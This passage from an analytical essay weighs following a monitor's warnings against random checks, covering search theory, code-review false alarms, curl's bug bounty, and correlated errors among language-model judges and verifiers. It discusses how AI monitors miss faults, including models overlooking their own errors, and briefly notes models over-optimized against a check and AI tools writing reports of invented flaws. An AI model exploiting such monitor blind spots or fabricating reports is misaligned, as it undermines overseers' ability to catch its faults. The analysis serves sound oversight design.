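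Random testing can be faster than working through targets one by one because each random test can hit any of the remaining targets. Suppose there are 100 targets and every random test hits one of them, each with equal probability. Hitting them all takes about 519 tests on average, or 5.2 per target. With 10,000 targets, the average is about 9.8 per target. A tester who works through the targets one by one is faster only if reaching a chosen target takes fewer tests than these averages. If a chosen target becomes much harder to reach as programs grow, random testing eventually becomes faster. Some branches also can't be reached by any input, and there is no general way to tell which, so a tester who insists on finishing each target may never get to the next.

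This is a good argument against persistence, but most ways of following warnings don't involve it. A searcher who follows the rule from search theory moves on when another place looks more promising, and a team that reviews each flagged change once moves on even sooner. Random testing also has an advantage here because an input may happen to reach a branch that nobody was aiming for. Choosing code changes to review at random gives no comparable benefit, since reading one change seldom reveals a bug in an unrelated one.

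Spreading effort evenly can also be wasteful. When Böhme wrote, Google was running a service that generated test inputs for more than 50 open-source projects and gave each project roughly the same amount of time. Testing stopped making progress on some programs after a few hours but was still making progress on others after days. Google could have moved time from the first group to the second without knowing where any particular bug was.

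### Screening without memory

In the testing models, the random tester wastes effort by repeating checks. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) describes a case in which a checker who follows suspicion wastes more. In its model of airport screening, officers select some passengers for extra checks. One person in a population of N is dangerous, and the officers know the exact probability pᵢ that it is person i. They keep no record of whom they have checked, so they may search a suspicious-looking frequent traveler many times.

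Let qᵢ be the probability that any given check falls on person i. If person i is the dangerous one, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach them. Averaged over everyone it might be, the expected number of checks is

Σ pᵢ/qᵢ.

If officers choose everyone with equal probability, qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If they choose people in proportion to suspicion, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is still N. On average, officers gain nothing by choosing this way, even if their suspicions are perfectly accurate. They reach suspicious people sooner, but if the dangerous person looks harmless, they spend a very long time rechecking the wrong people.

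A small increase in qᵢ reduces the expected number of checks, Σpᵢ/qᵢ, at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². The best rates make pᵢ/qᵢ² equal for everyone, since otherwise moving some checking from one person to another would reduce the sum. This means qᵢ should be proportional to √pᵢ, so someone who is nine times as likely to be the culprit should get three times as many checks. The expected number of checks is then (Σ√pᵢ)², which is never more than N.

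Press's result therefore supports weaker profiling, as Scientific American's *Face Value* reported, but not abandoning suspicion altogether. *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), a news item from his university, UT Austin, attributed to him the stronger claim that racial profiling does no better than uniform random sampling. The mathematics shows this only for the average search time, and only when profiling is directly proportional to suspicion.

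We can apply the rule to the code example, assuming a single bug among the 10,000 changes. The bug has a 0.6 probability of being in one of the 555 flagged changes and a 0.4 probability of being in one of the 9,445 unflagged ones, with each probability spread equally within its group. The sum of the square roots of the changes' probabilities is √(555 × 0.6) + √(9,445 × 0.4), or about 79.7, and its square is about 6,350.

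| How reviewers choose changes | Share of checks on flagged changes | Average checks to find the bug | Chance of finding it in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly, with repeats | 5.55% | 10,000 | 5% |
| In proportion to suspicion, with repeats | 60% | 10,000 | 26% |
| By the square-root rule, with repeats | 23% | about 6,350 | 13% |
| In random order, no repeats | 5.55% | about 5,000 | 5% |
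| Flagged first, no repeats | 100% until they run out | about 2,280 | 54% |

The last two rows show how much depends on the missing records. A team that keeps a list of the changes it has reviewed never checks one twice, and then starting with the flagged changes takes less than half as long as going in random order. Press notes that the fastest method would be for an all-powerful authority to rank the whole population by suspicion and screen each person once, but that a government may be unable or unwilling to do so. Most software teams can use a spreadsheet to rank changes by suspicion and record which ones they have reviewed.

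The last column shows a different problem. In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, a response to a later article by Press, Meng (2011) asked whether screeners should minimize the time to detection or the probability of escape. The answer greatly affects the ranking. Uniform and proportional sampling need the same number of checks on average, but proportional sampling is about five times as likely to find the bug within 500 checks. A few extremely long searches for unflagged bugs raise its average, and a team that stops after 500 checks never completes them. Uniform sampling becomes more likely to have found the bug only after about 15,900 checks, which is more than the number of changes. When few checks are possible, even the square-root rule does worse than proportional sampling.

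The same figures apply when there are several bugs, if the aim is to reduce the average time to find each one. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post that derives the rule, also recommends it for finding the first of several good items as soon as possible. That doesn't follow, because finding any one of them would end the search, so the expected time has a different formula.

Press's case is stronger when checks sometimes miss faults. If a check on item i detects a fault with probability sᵢ, finding the fault takes 1/(sᵢ·qᵢ) checks on average, and Graduate Descent shows that the best rates are proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ). An item whose fault would be detected by only a quarter of checks should therefore get twice as many checks as an equally suspicious item whose fault would always be detected. Unreliable checks also force a team with good records to recheck items, which shrinks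 its advantage. In numerical examples with 1,000 candidates, Press found that the square-root rule came closer to the best possible plan as checks became less reliable.

The square-root rule also offers some protection against a bad monitor. If the bug is no likelier to be in a flagged change than in any other, but reviewers without records still believe the figure of 0.6, sampling in proportion to suspicion would take about 22,400 checks on average, more than twice as many as uniform sampling. The square-root rule would take about 11,700, only 17% more than uniform sampling. Reviewers who keep records and never repeat a check would need about 5,000 checks in any order, so they would lose only the resources spent on the monitor and its false alarms.

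## The case for passing on only warnings that are likely right

So far we have assumed that a false alarm only wastes one of the team's reviews. People who build tools for developers think false alarms also affect how developers treat later warnings. A developer who has just spent half an hour disproving a warning may read the next one less carefully, and after enough false alarms may turn the tool off and miss the correct warnings too.

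### OpenAI's criterion

Trębacz and colleagues build this harm into a formula. Their code reviewer should post a comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected costs, so that this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Write p for the chance that the comment is correct, S for the cost that catching the bug saves, V for the cost of verifying the comment and F for the cost of a false alarm. The developer pays V whether the comment is right or wrong. The sum pS − V − (1 − p)F is positive when

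p > (V + F) / (S + F).

V already includes the time it takes to find out that a comment is wrong, so F covers only the harm that follows, such as a needless change to sound code or a loss of trust. F can be large even when a false alarm only slightly raises the chance that a team drops the tool. If the tool would save the team 500 hours over the coming years, and each false alarm raises that chance by one in a thousand, F is half an hour.

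The table gives the lowest precision at which a warning is worth posting if verification takes half an hour.

| Hours saved by catching the bug | No further harm from a false alarm | Half an hour of harm | Five hours of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.2% |

The monitor in the code example has a precision of 10.8%. If a false alarm does half an hour of harm and a caught bug saves ten hours, each warning saves the team about 8 minutes on average. If a caught bug saves only one hour, each warning loses the team about 50 minutes on average. If fixing a problem saves less time than it takes to verify the warning, the warning isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

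They publish no values for these costs, and they call their balance between precision and sensitivity an opinionated guess. Developers can change that balance with instructions for a whole repository or a single package, so a team could ask for less certain warnings on its login code than on its internal scripts.

The formula also helps explain why OpenAI accepts over-sensitive checks when it trains models to write code. In training, an automated check grades the model's output and no developer reads the warnings, so V and F are both small. If each were 0.01 hours and a caught error were worth one hour, a warning would need only a 2% chance of being right. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the author intended. False alarms in training can still do harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model optimized too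 heavily against such a check may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code, which would frustrate the people reviewing it.

### What developers did with the comments

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of the reactions developers left on comments were positive.

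If 46% were the reviewer's precision, and V and F were half an hour each, a correct comment would have to save about 1.7 hours for the average comment to break even. But whether an author edits the code doesn't prove whether the comment was right. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with it, especially since authors often have Codex make the change. And in a talk on the project, Trębacz said she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then dug into it for an hour and found the reviewer was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain. The positive reactions come only from developers who bothered to react.

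The lower figure for Codex's own code could mean that the reviewer is worse at judging it, since the same model writes and reviews the code and may miss the same mistakes in both roles. Developers could also care less about suggestions on code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but edit rates can't establish that.

Other measures of acceptance give very different figures. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI agents left on open-source Python projects. Developers or agents had marked about 71% of them as resolved, which takes one click and doesn't require changing the code. Only 7% of the unresolved comments had received a reply, so for most of them the reason developers took no action is unknown. When developers did explain, the most common reasons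 were that the suggestion was incorrect or that they had written the code that way on purpose. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) instead counts changes to the code, which followed 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of valid human comments.

How a tool presents its warnings also affects these rates. TechBeacon reports that when Facebook moved one analysis, unchanged, into the tool its developers already used for code review, the share of warnings they fixed rose to over 70%.

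### How many false alarms developers accept

Developers have worked for much longer with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers, and 375 replied. They asked for the highest "false positive rate" developers would tolerate, meaning the share of a tool's warnings that are wrong (one minus precision). Of those who answered, 90% would accept a rate of 5%, 47% would accept 15% and 24% would accept 20%.

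Christakis and Bird advise toolmakers to aim for no more than 15–20% false positives. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, cite their survey as showing that developers expect less than 20%. However, three-quarters of the developers surveyed would reject a tool that reached 20%.

Google set a stricter limit, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. An analysis that posts warnings during code review may have up to 10% "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see and don't act on. An analysis that stops the program from compiling may have none. Under the formula, this difference makes sense because a false alarm that stops a developer from working does far more harm than an unhelpful comment.

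Google counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the developer misunderstands it. For example, developers complained roughly once a week that a warning about a formatting function was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the complaints stopped when the team reworded it. Google's limit on false alarms therefore covers clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a tool whose warnings are correct 90% of the time could still exceed it.

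These ceilings make sense only for some kinds of bugs. Suppose verification takes half an hour, a warning is 80% likely to be right, and the bug would waste an hour if missed. Withholding the warning is reasonable only if a false alarm does at least 1.5 hours of harm beyond the time spent checking it. If the bug would waste ten hours, that figure rises to 37.5. A low ceiling is plausible for the many static analysis warnings that concern style or small improvements, but it would be a poor rule for security holes.

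When Christakis and Bird made developers choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real problems, and 50.7% preferred the reverse. The developers ranked false alarms third among 15 complaints about what made the tools hard to use, and missed problems second to last. That may be partly because developers notice every false alarm but seldom learn of a missed problem. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that researchers once thought nobody would use a tool with many false alarms, and observes that some groups of developers had since come to accept them.

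The evidence that noisy tools get switched off is also mixed. Google tried three times to make an analyzer called FindBugs part of its developers' routine. During one week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. The third attempt ended in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the warnings. In the Microsoft survey, however, only 9% of developers had used such tools and then stopped. The main reasons they gave were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and failure to find a tool that suited them. In about half of the cases where no tool suited them, the programming language was the reason. False alarms may have influenced some of those decisions, but few developers seem to have stopped using the tools because of false alarms alone.

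### The curl project

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. From April 2019, the project offered rewards to outsiders who reported security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on January 31, 2026. Here the reports are the warnings, and the security team's assessment is the check.

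*The end of the curl bug-bounty* shows that precision, the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities, fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025 onward. Stenberg blamed AI-written reports of invented flaws and worse work from people, some of whom he suspected of hiding their use of AI. According to LWN, he had first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open a new account the next day.

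Low precision alone hadn't bothered him. After five and a half years of rewards, 73 of 477 reports had led to confirmed vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described no bug, yet he called the program an undisputed success. The team could dismiss most bad reports within minutes, but then AI tools made it easy to produce long, plausible reports that took much longer to disprove.

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. At 5%, it spends 30 to 240 hours. A vulnerability in software on billions of devices may well do more harm than the loss of 240 hours of work, in which case these reports would still have passed OpenAI's criterion. But the work that protects curl's users falls on a team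 of seven, some of whom may have only three hours a week for the project. Stenberg also describes a serious mental toll, which belongs under F.

Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have been practically gone since the spring, and his *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) puts the confirmed share of reports back at 15–16%. Ending the rewards may have helped, but developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same change, so better AI models probably explain much of it.

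The team's workload grew anyway. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). During one stretch in October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted about ten a day. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he puts the work at hours to days per issue and notes that better reports take longer to assess. In response, the project decided to handle all but the most severe vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help. Higher precision saves attention only if the number of warnings doesn't grow to match.

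Precision also depends on what counts as a fault. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any bug does. The project had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the first figure. Even so, Stenberg is considering leaving the service because the problems it finds are so trivial. In the formula, p is high for bugs in general, but S is small.

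### Whether to warn and where to look

OpenAI's criterion determines whether a warning is worth a developer's time. A team committed to 500 reviews pays V wherever it looks, so V drops out of the comparison. If both kinds of review take equally long and find every bug, a random review saves bS on average, where b is the base rate, and raises no false alarm. A review of a flagged change saves pS − (1 − p)F. The flagged change is the better choice when

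p > (bS + F) / (S + F).

If false alarms do no harm beyond the time they take, F is zero and the condition becomes p > b, which is the earlier rule that lift must exceed 1. If each false alarm does half an hour of further harm and the base rate is 1%, the threshold is 5.7% when a bug wastes ten hours and 34% when it wastes one. Under OpenAI's criterion, the thresholds are 9.5% and 67%. The code example's 10.8% is too low when a bug wastes one hour, and the team would do better to review changes at random.

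Toolmakers are right that false alarms can outweigh the benefit of a high lift. How often they do depends largely on who receives the warnings. A developer who gets unrequested comments while working on something else may soon stop reading them. An auditor whose job is to check a list of possible problems, and who expects most to be false alarms, is much less likely to lose trust in the warnings.

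Holding back weak warnings also lowers sensitivity. Suppose the monitor in the code example can sort its 555 warnings into strong and weak ones, a caught bug saves ten hours, and V and F are half an hour each.

| | Strong warnings | Weak warnings | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 45 | 510 | 9,445 |
| Faulty changes | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Share faulty | 67% | 5.9% | 0.42% |
| Average net gain per review, in hours | 6.0 | −0.38 | −0.46 |

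The 555 warnings pass OpenAI's criterion as a group, but the 510 weak ones fail it on their own. A team that is free to stop should review the 45 strong warnings and then move on to other work. A team that will do 500 reviews regardless should spend the other 455 on weak warnings, because reviewing unflagged changes loses even more. It would find about 57 bugs, compared with about 33 if the tool showed only the strong warnings and the team picked its other 455 reviews at random.

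A better monitor can reduce this loss. When Trębacz and colleagues let a model read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. They describe the sensitivity they gave up as modest, but they can't know how many bugs remain undiscovered. Their test of how much the reviewer catches with less computation counted only issues that people had already identified.

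Developers may also read too much into the absence of a comment, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If the reviewer holds back every warning below 67%, a change with a 50% chance of a serious bug looks the same to its author as one with almost no chance. A team can partly avoid this by showing authors only the strong warnings and saving the weak ones, with their scores, for whoever assigns the remaining reviews.

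## The case for splitting checks between warnings and random samples

In the code example, we know that the monitor misses 40 of the 100 faulty changes only because we made up the numbers. A real team that reviews only flagged changes can measure the monitor's precision, because it sees how many warnings are right, but not its sensitivity, which also depends on bugs in changes that nobody reads.

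Suppose a team reviews all 555 flagged changes and finds 60 bugs. If the unflagged changes contain no bugs, the monitor's sensitivity is 100%. If they contain 40, it is 60%, and if they contain 400, it is 13%. The review results are the same in all three cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what can be concluded from partial checks without assumptions about the unchecked items. By that formula, a team that finds 54 bugs in 500 flagged changes and leaves 9,500 changes unchecked knows only that the total lies between 54 and 9,554. Auditors who split their budget between warnings and random samples find fewer bugs but narrow that range.

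### Retraining on the results

The missing information does more harm if the team retrains the monitor on its review results. If the team labels unflagged changes as sound, the 40 missed bugs enter the training data as examples of good code, and the new monitor is even less likely to flag similar bugs. Leaving out unreviewed changes avoids the false labels, but the monitor still gets no examples of the bugs it misses.

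A verifier can also become worse at predicting failures when the items it checks change. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a language model on school math problems, where an answer succeeded only if it was correct and in the required format. A separate verifier scored the format. Training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, so nearly all the remaining failures were well-formatted wrong answers. The format verifier's AUROC for separating successes from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, about chance, although it still recognized badly formatted answers with 99.5% accuracy. Even a perfect format verifier's AUROC would have fallen to 0.52.

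A team that saw such a drop might retrain the verifier on fresh outputs. When Cieślak and Łubiński tried this on an ECG benchmark, using overall success as the label, the verifier got worse at its own task in every paired comparison. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented this decline.

Random examples may not be enough to train a monitor. In a test on emotions in text, a verifier trained with only eight examples of the relevant failure had an AUROC of 0.545, and adding 80 random examples hardly changed it. The team's random reviews would also be poor training data, because 100 unflagged changes contain only 0.42 bugs on average. Random reviews can show that the monitor is missing bugs, but the team should also keep every bug it has found to train the next monitor.

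### What a random share costs

Suppose the team moves 100 of its 500 reviews from flagged changes to randomly chosen unflagged ones. On average, those 100 reviews will find 0.4 bugs instead of 10.8, so the team will find about 10 fewer bugs.

The 100 random reviews will probably find none of the 40 missed bugs. Each bug has a 100 in 9,445 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 40 is about (1 − 100/9,445)⁴⁰, or 65%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would need nearly 700 random reviews, which is more than its whole budget.

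| Reviews moved to unflagged changes | Bugs found in 500 reviews | Chance of finding a missed bug | Highest plausible share of faulty unflagged changes if the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 0% | no limit |
| 50 | 49 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 | 44 | 35% | 3% |
| 250 | 28 | 66% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 2 | 89% | 0.6% |

The last column uses the rule of three. If n random reviews of unflagged changes find no faults, the faulty share of those changes is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, when a share r is faulty, n random reviews find no faults with a probability of about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3.

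If 100 reviews find no bugs, the team can rule out a faulty share above 3%. A 3% share would mean about 283 missed bugs, so the monitor's sensitivity could still be as low as 17%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% this way would take about 3,300 reviews with no bugs found, which is unlikely unless the monitor misses almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bug they come across. If they catch only 70%, the upper limit on the faulty share rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n, where n is the number of reviews.

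If the team gets a new batch of 10,000 changes every week, it can combine its random samples. Over seven weeks, 700 random reviews would find about three bugs that the monitor missed, but the team would miss about 73 others that it would have found by using those reviews to check warnings. Three finds are compatible with the monitor missing anywhere from 8 to 118 bugs a week, or a sensitivity between 34% and 88%. That range is wide, but it rules out a monitor that misses nine bugs in ten. The estimate is valid only if the monitor and the kind of code have stayed much the same for all seven weeks.

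The worse the monitor, the fewer bugs the team misses by moving some reviews from flagged changes to randomly chosen ones. For the weak monitor described earlier, with a lift of 1.25, moving 100 reviews means finding about 0.3 fewer bugs. When there are more reviews than flags, the team can check some changes at random without missing any extra bugs. With 655 reviews, 100 would go to unflagged changes anyway, and the team may as well choose those at random unless it has a score to rank them by.

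### Sampling rates that depend on the score

When reviews are scarce, a score also reduces the number of bugs lost to random sampling. In the earlier example with 45 strong and 510 weak warnings, 5.9% of the weak ones are right. If the team diverts 100 reviews from weak warnings to random samples, it loses about 5.5 bugs instead of 10.

More generally, the team can give each change its own chance of review, high for suspicious changes and low, but never zero, for the rest. To estimate the total number of bugs, it counts each bug it finds as 1 divided by its chance of review, so a bug that had a one in ten chance counts as ten. The estimate is right on average even if the monitor's scores are poor, because bugs that the team is less likely to find count for more.

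Suppose the team reviews all 45 strong warnings, 355 of the weak ones and 100 unflagged changes. Each bug found counts once if it had a strong warning, 1.44 times if it had a weak one and about 94 times if it had none. If the team finds 30 bugs in the first group, 21 in the second and none in the third, it estimates 60 in total. If it also finds one in the third group, the estimate is 155. The true total is 100. The method is correct on average, but here a single bug found in an unflagged change more than doubles the estimate.

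Choi and colleagues applied the same principle to estimating a model's accuracy on exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group and weighted each group's accuracy by its size. The estimate was unbiased even if the stated confidence was far too high. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 checked answers, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each group got checks in proportion to its size. It was off by 4.6 points when all groups got the same number, because most answers fell into a few large groups. The best possible allocation, which nobody could know in advance, reduced the error only to 2.4 points.

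Choosing 200 answers completely at random would give an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence saved roughly a fifth of the checks. Spreading the checks equally over the groups was much worse than ignoring confidence.

These designs aim to measure how many faults there are, which requires a very different allocation of checks from finding them. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. In the code example, this allocation would send 22% of reviews to flagged changes, almost the same as under the square-root rule.

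| Flagged changes reviewed | Unflagged changes reviewed | Bugs found | Typical error in the estimated total of 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 54 | no estimate possible |
| 400 | 100 | 44 | 61 |
| 110 | 390 | 14 | 34 |
| 28 (all chosen at random) | 472 | 5 | 43 |

Even the most accurate way to allocate the reviews gives only a rough estimate, and it finds just a quarter as many bugs as following the warnings does. A team that needs a precise figure every week can't get it from 500 reviews.

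Choi and colleagues also asked whether a second model could replace some of the human checks. If a judge model accepts a share q of all answers, a share s of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of answers that are correct is (q − f)/(s − f). But people still have to label some answers to measure s and f. Of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, only 6 needed fewer human labels than random checking. The largest saving was about 30% of the labels, before counting those needed to find enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking at random. On a second benchmark, with images as well as text, no pairing saved labels.

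The code example shows why this is difficult. With the monitor's true error rates, the same kind of formula gives the correct total of 100 bugs. If the team estimated the false-positive rate as 5.5% instead of 5%, it would calculate only 9 bugs.

A related method, prediction-powered inference, makes an estimate from the model's predictions for all items and corrects it with a small human-labeled sample. Choi and colleagues caution that when there are few labels, determining how much to rely on the predictions can itself add a lot of uncertainty.

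### Starting at random and switching

Böhme and Paul's proposed hybrid divides the testing time instead. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c, so the tester switches from random to systematic tests once the next random discovery is likely to take more than c units.

If all classes of inputs are the same size, the hybrid should switch from random to systematic testing once random tests have covered a share 1 − 1/c of the classes. With 1,000 classes and c = 5, that means 800 classes, which takes about 1,610 random tests. Systematic tests then cover the other 200 classes at 5 units each, bringing the total to about 2,610 units. Systematic testing alone would take 5,000 units, and random testing alone about 7,490 on average. In practice, testers don't know how many classes there are, so the hybrid fits a curve to the times of earlier discoveries to predict when the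 next will come.

Böhme and Paul simulated four patterns of class sizes using a simpler rule, which was to switch after 25 units without a discovery. In three of the patterns, the hybrid found more errors in a given time than either method alone and reached a given level of confidence sooner. In the most uneven pattern, it did about as well as the better method, though it fell slightly behind for a while. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because they assumed that switching takes no time and that systematic tests never get harder to produce.

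A team with a monitor would switch in the opposite direction, from flagged changes to unflagged ones. If it looks only at the current yield, it will review all 555 flagged changes before any unflagged ones. The hybrid therefore doesn't justify early random checks when the team knows the yield from both groups. But the team needs some random checks to learn the yield from unflagged changes.

### Bugs that several models miss

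If two monitors flag bugs independently of each other, adding the second may take less checking than random sampling to show how many bugs the first one misses. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. Suppose each monitor flags 60 of 100 bugs, and the team reviews every flagged change. The team will find about 84 bugs, including about 36 that both monitors flagged. The ecologists' formula multiplies the two monitors' totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 60 × 60/36 = 100 bugs, so the team correctly infers that both monitors missed 16.

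The calculation gives too low a total if the monitors tend to miss the same bugs. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, both would flag about 45 of the same bugs, and together they would flag 75 different ones. The formula then gives 80 bugs, so the team would think 5 bugs had escaped both monitors when 25 had.

A correlation of 0.39 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it among nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. On average, k judges with an error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed,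 they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings.

Figures for other panels are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using another company's model helped, but not much. The panel still did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best judge.

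Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for people.

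*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) appears to contradict this, but its results don't show that verifiers' errors are independent. It reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, and concludes that the models fail in different ways. If two verifiers each err independently on 30% of items, both will be wrong on about 18% of the items where at least one is wrong. If they each err on 10%, the overlap will be about 5%. An overlap of 16–21% could therefore mean either independent errors or strongly correlated ones, depending on how often the verifiers are wrong.

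For a software team, the most important correlation is between the monitor and the model that writes the code. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. A monitor that catches 60% of other people's bugs in a test set might therefore catch only about 35% of the bugs written by the same model that it runs on.

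A second review can catch more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts generated by Claude. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so much of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to exclude one set of results because he couldn't confirm that a model had produced them.

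In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models revise solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised it to 84.5%. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, and Claude's review of its own work left it unchanged. Only one of the two mixed pairs gained, which suggests that the benefit of cross-model review depends on more than the models having different blind spots.

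*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how often a verifier accepts the errors the working model actually makes. Using a different model as the verifier doesn't help if both models rely on the same outdated document. If 20 of the 100 bugs are of a kind no available model recognizes, they will remain however many models read the code. To learn about them, the team needs to check changes that no model selected, using methods that don't depend on models.

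### New kinds of fault

A monitor can also get worse because the faults change. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studied detectors that classify network traffic as harmless or as an attack. A detector may confidently classify a new type of attack as harmless, and reviewers who check only the cases it is least certain about will then never see that attack.

Tao and Jiang let reviewers check 10% of all cases. Under their method, a third of the usual queue would be replaced with cases where the detector's verdicts are unusual given its verdicts on connected cases. Reviewers first check randomly drawn pairs, each with one case that would enter the queue and one that would leave it. They adopt the new queue if these results give it at least a 95% chance of correcting more errors than the usual queue in the remaining cases.

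In the four main experiments, deciding whether to adopt the new queue used 5–7% of the review budget. Even after accounting for the checks used for the test, the number of corrected errors rose from 225 to 328, from 1,098 to 1,887, from 440 to 781 and from 383 to 463. In each experiment, reviewers corrected more errors on the new attack type and fewer on everything else, with the decrease ranging from slight to considerable. In a control task where the new queue was worse, the test rejected it after 66 checks. Testing the queue lost 23 corrections out of 1,120, whereas adopting it untested would have lost 257.

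Tao and Jiang chose the tasks in retrospect, and an existing ranking method corrected more errors on two of the four. They also assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Still, the experiments show that choosing between two plans can take few random checks, because the team needs to sample only the cases on which the plans differ.

Unlike the pairs, a plain random sample provides information about cases outside both queues. If a new kind of bug appears in 1% of unflagged changes, a team that reviews 100 randomly chosen unflagged changes each week has a 63% chance of seeing the bug in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

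### People who avoid checks

People who know where checks will happen may avoid them. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. Suppose a benefit agency decides whether to check a claim, and the claimant decides whether to cheat. A check costs the agency 1 and always detects cheating. Undetected cheating costs the agency 10 and earns the claimant 2, and a claimant who is caught loses 8.

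| | Agency checks | Agency doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant is honest | Agency −1, claimant 0 | Agency 0, claimant 0 |
| Claimant cheats | Agency −1, claimant −8 | Agency −10, claimant +2 |

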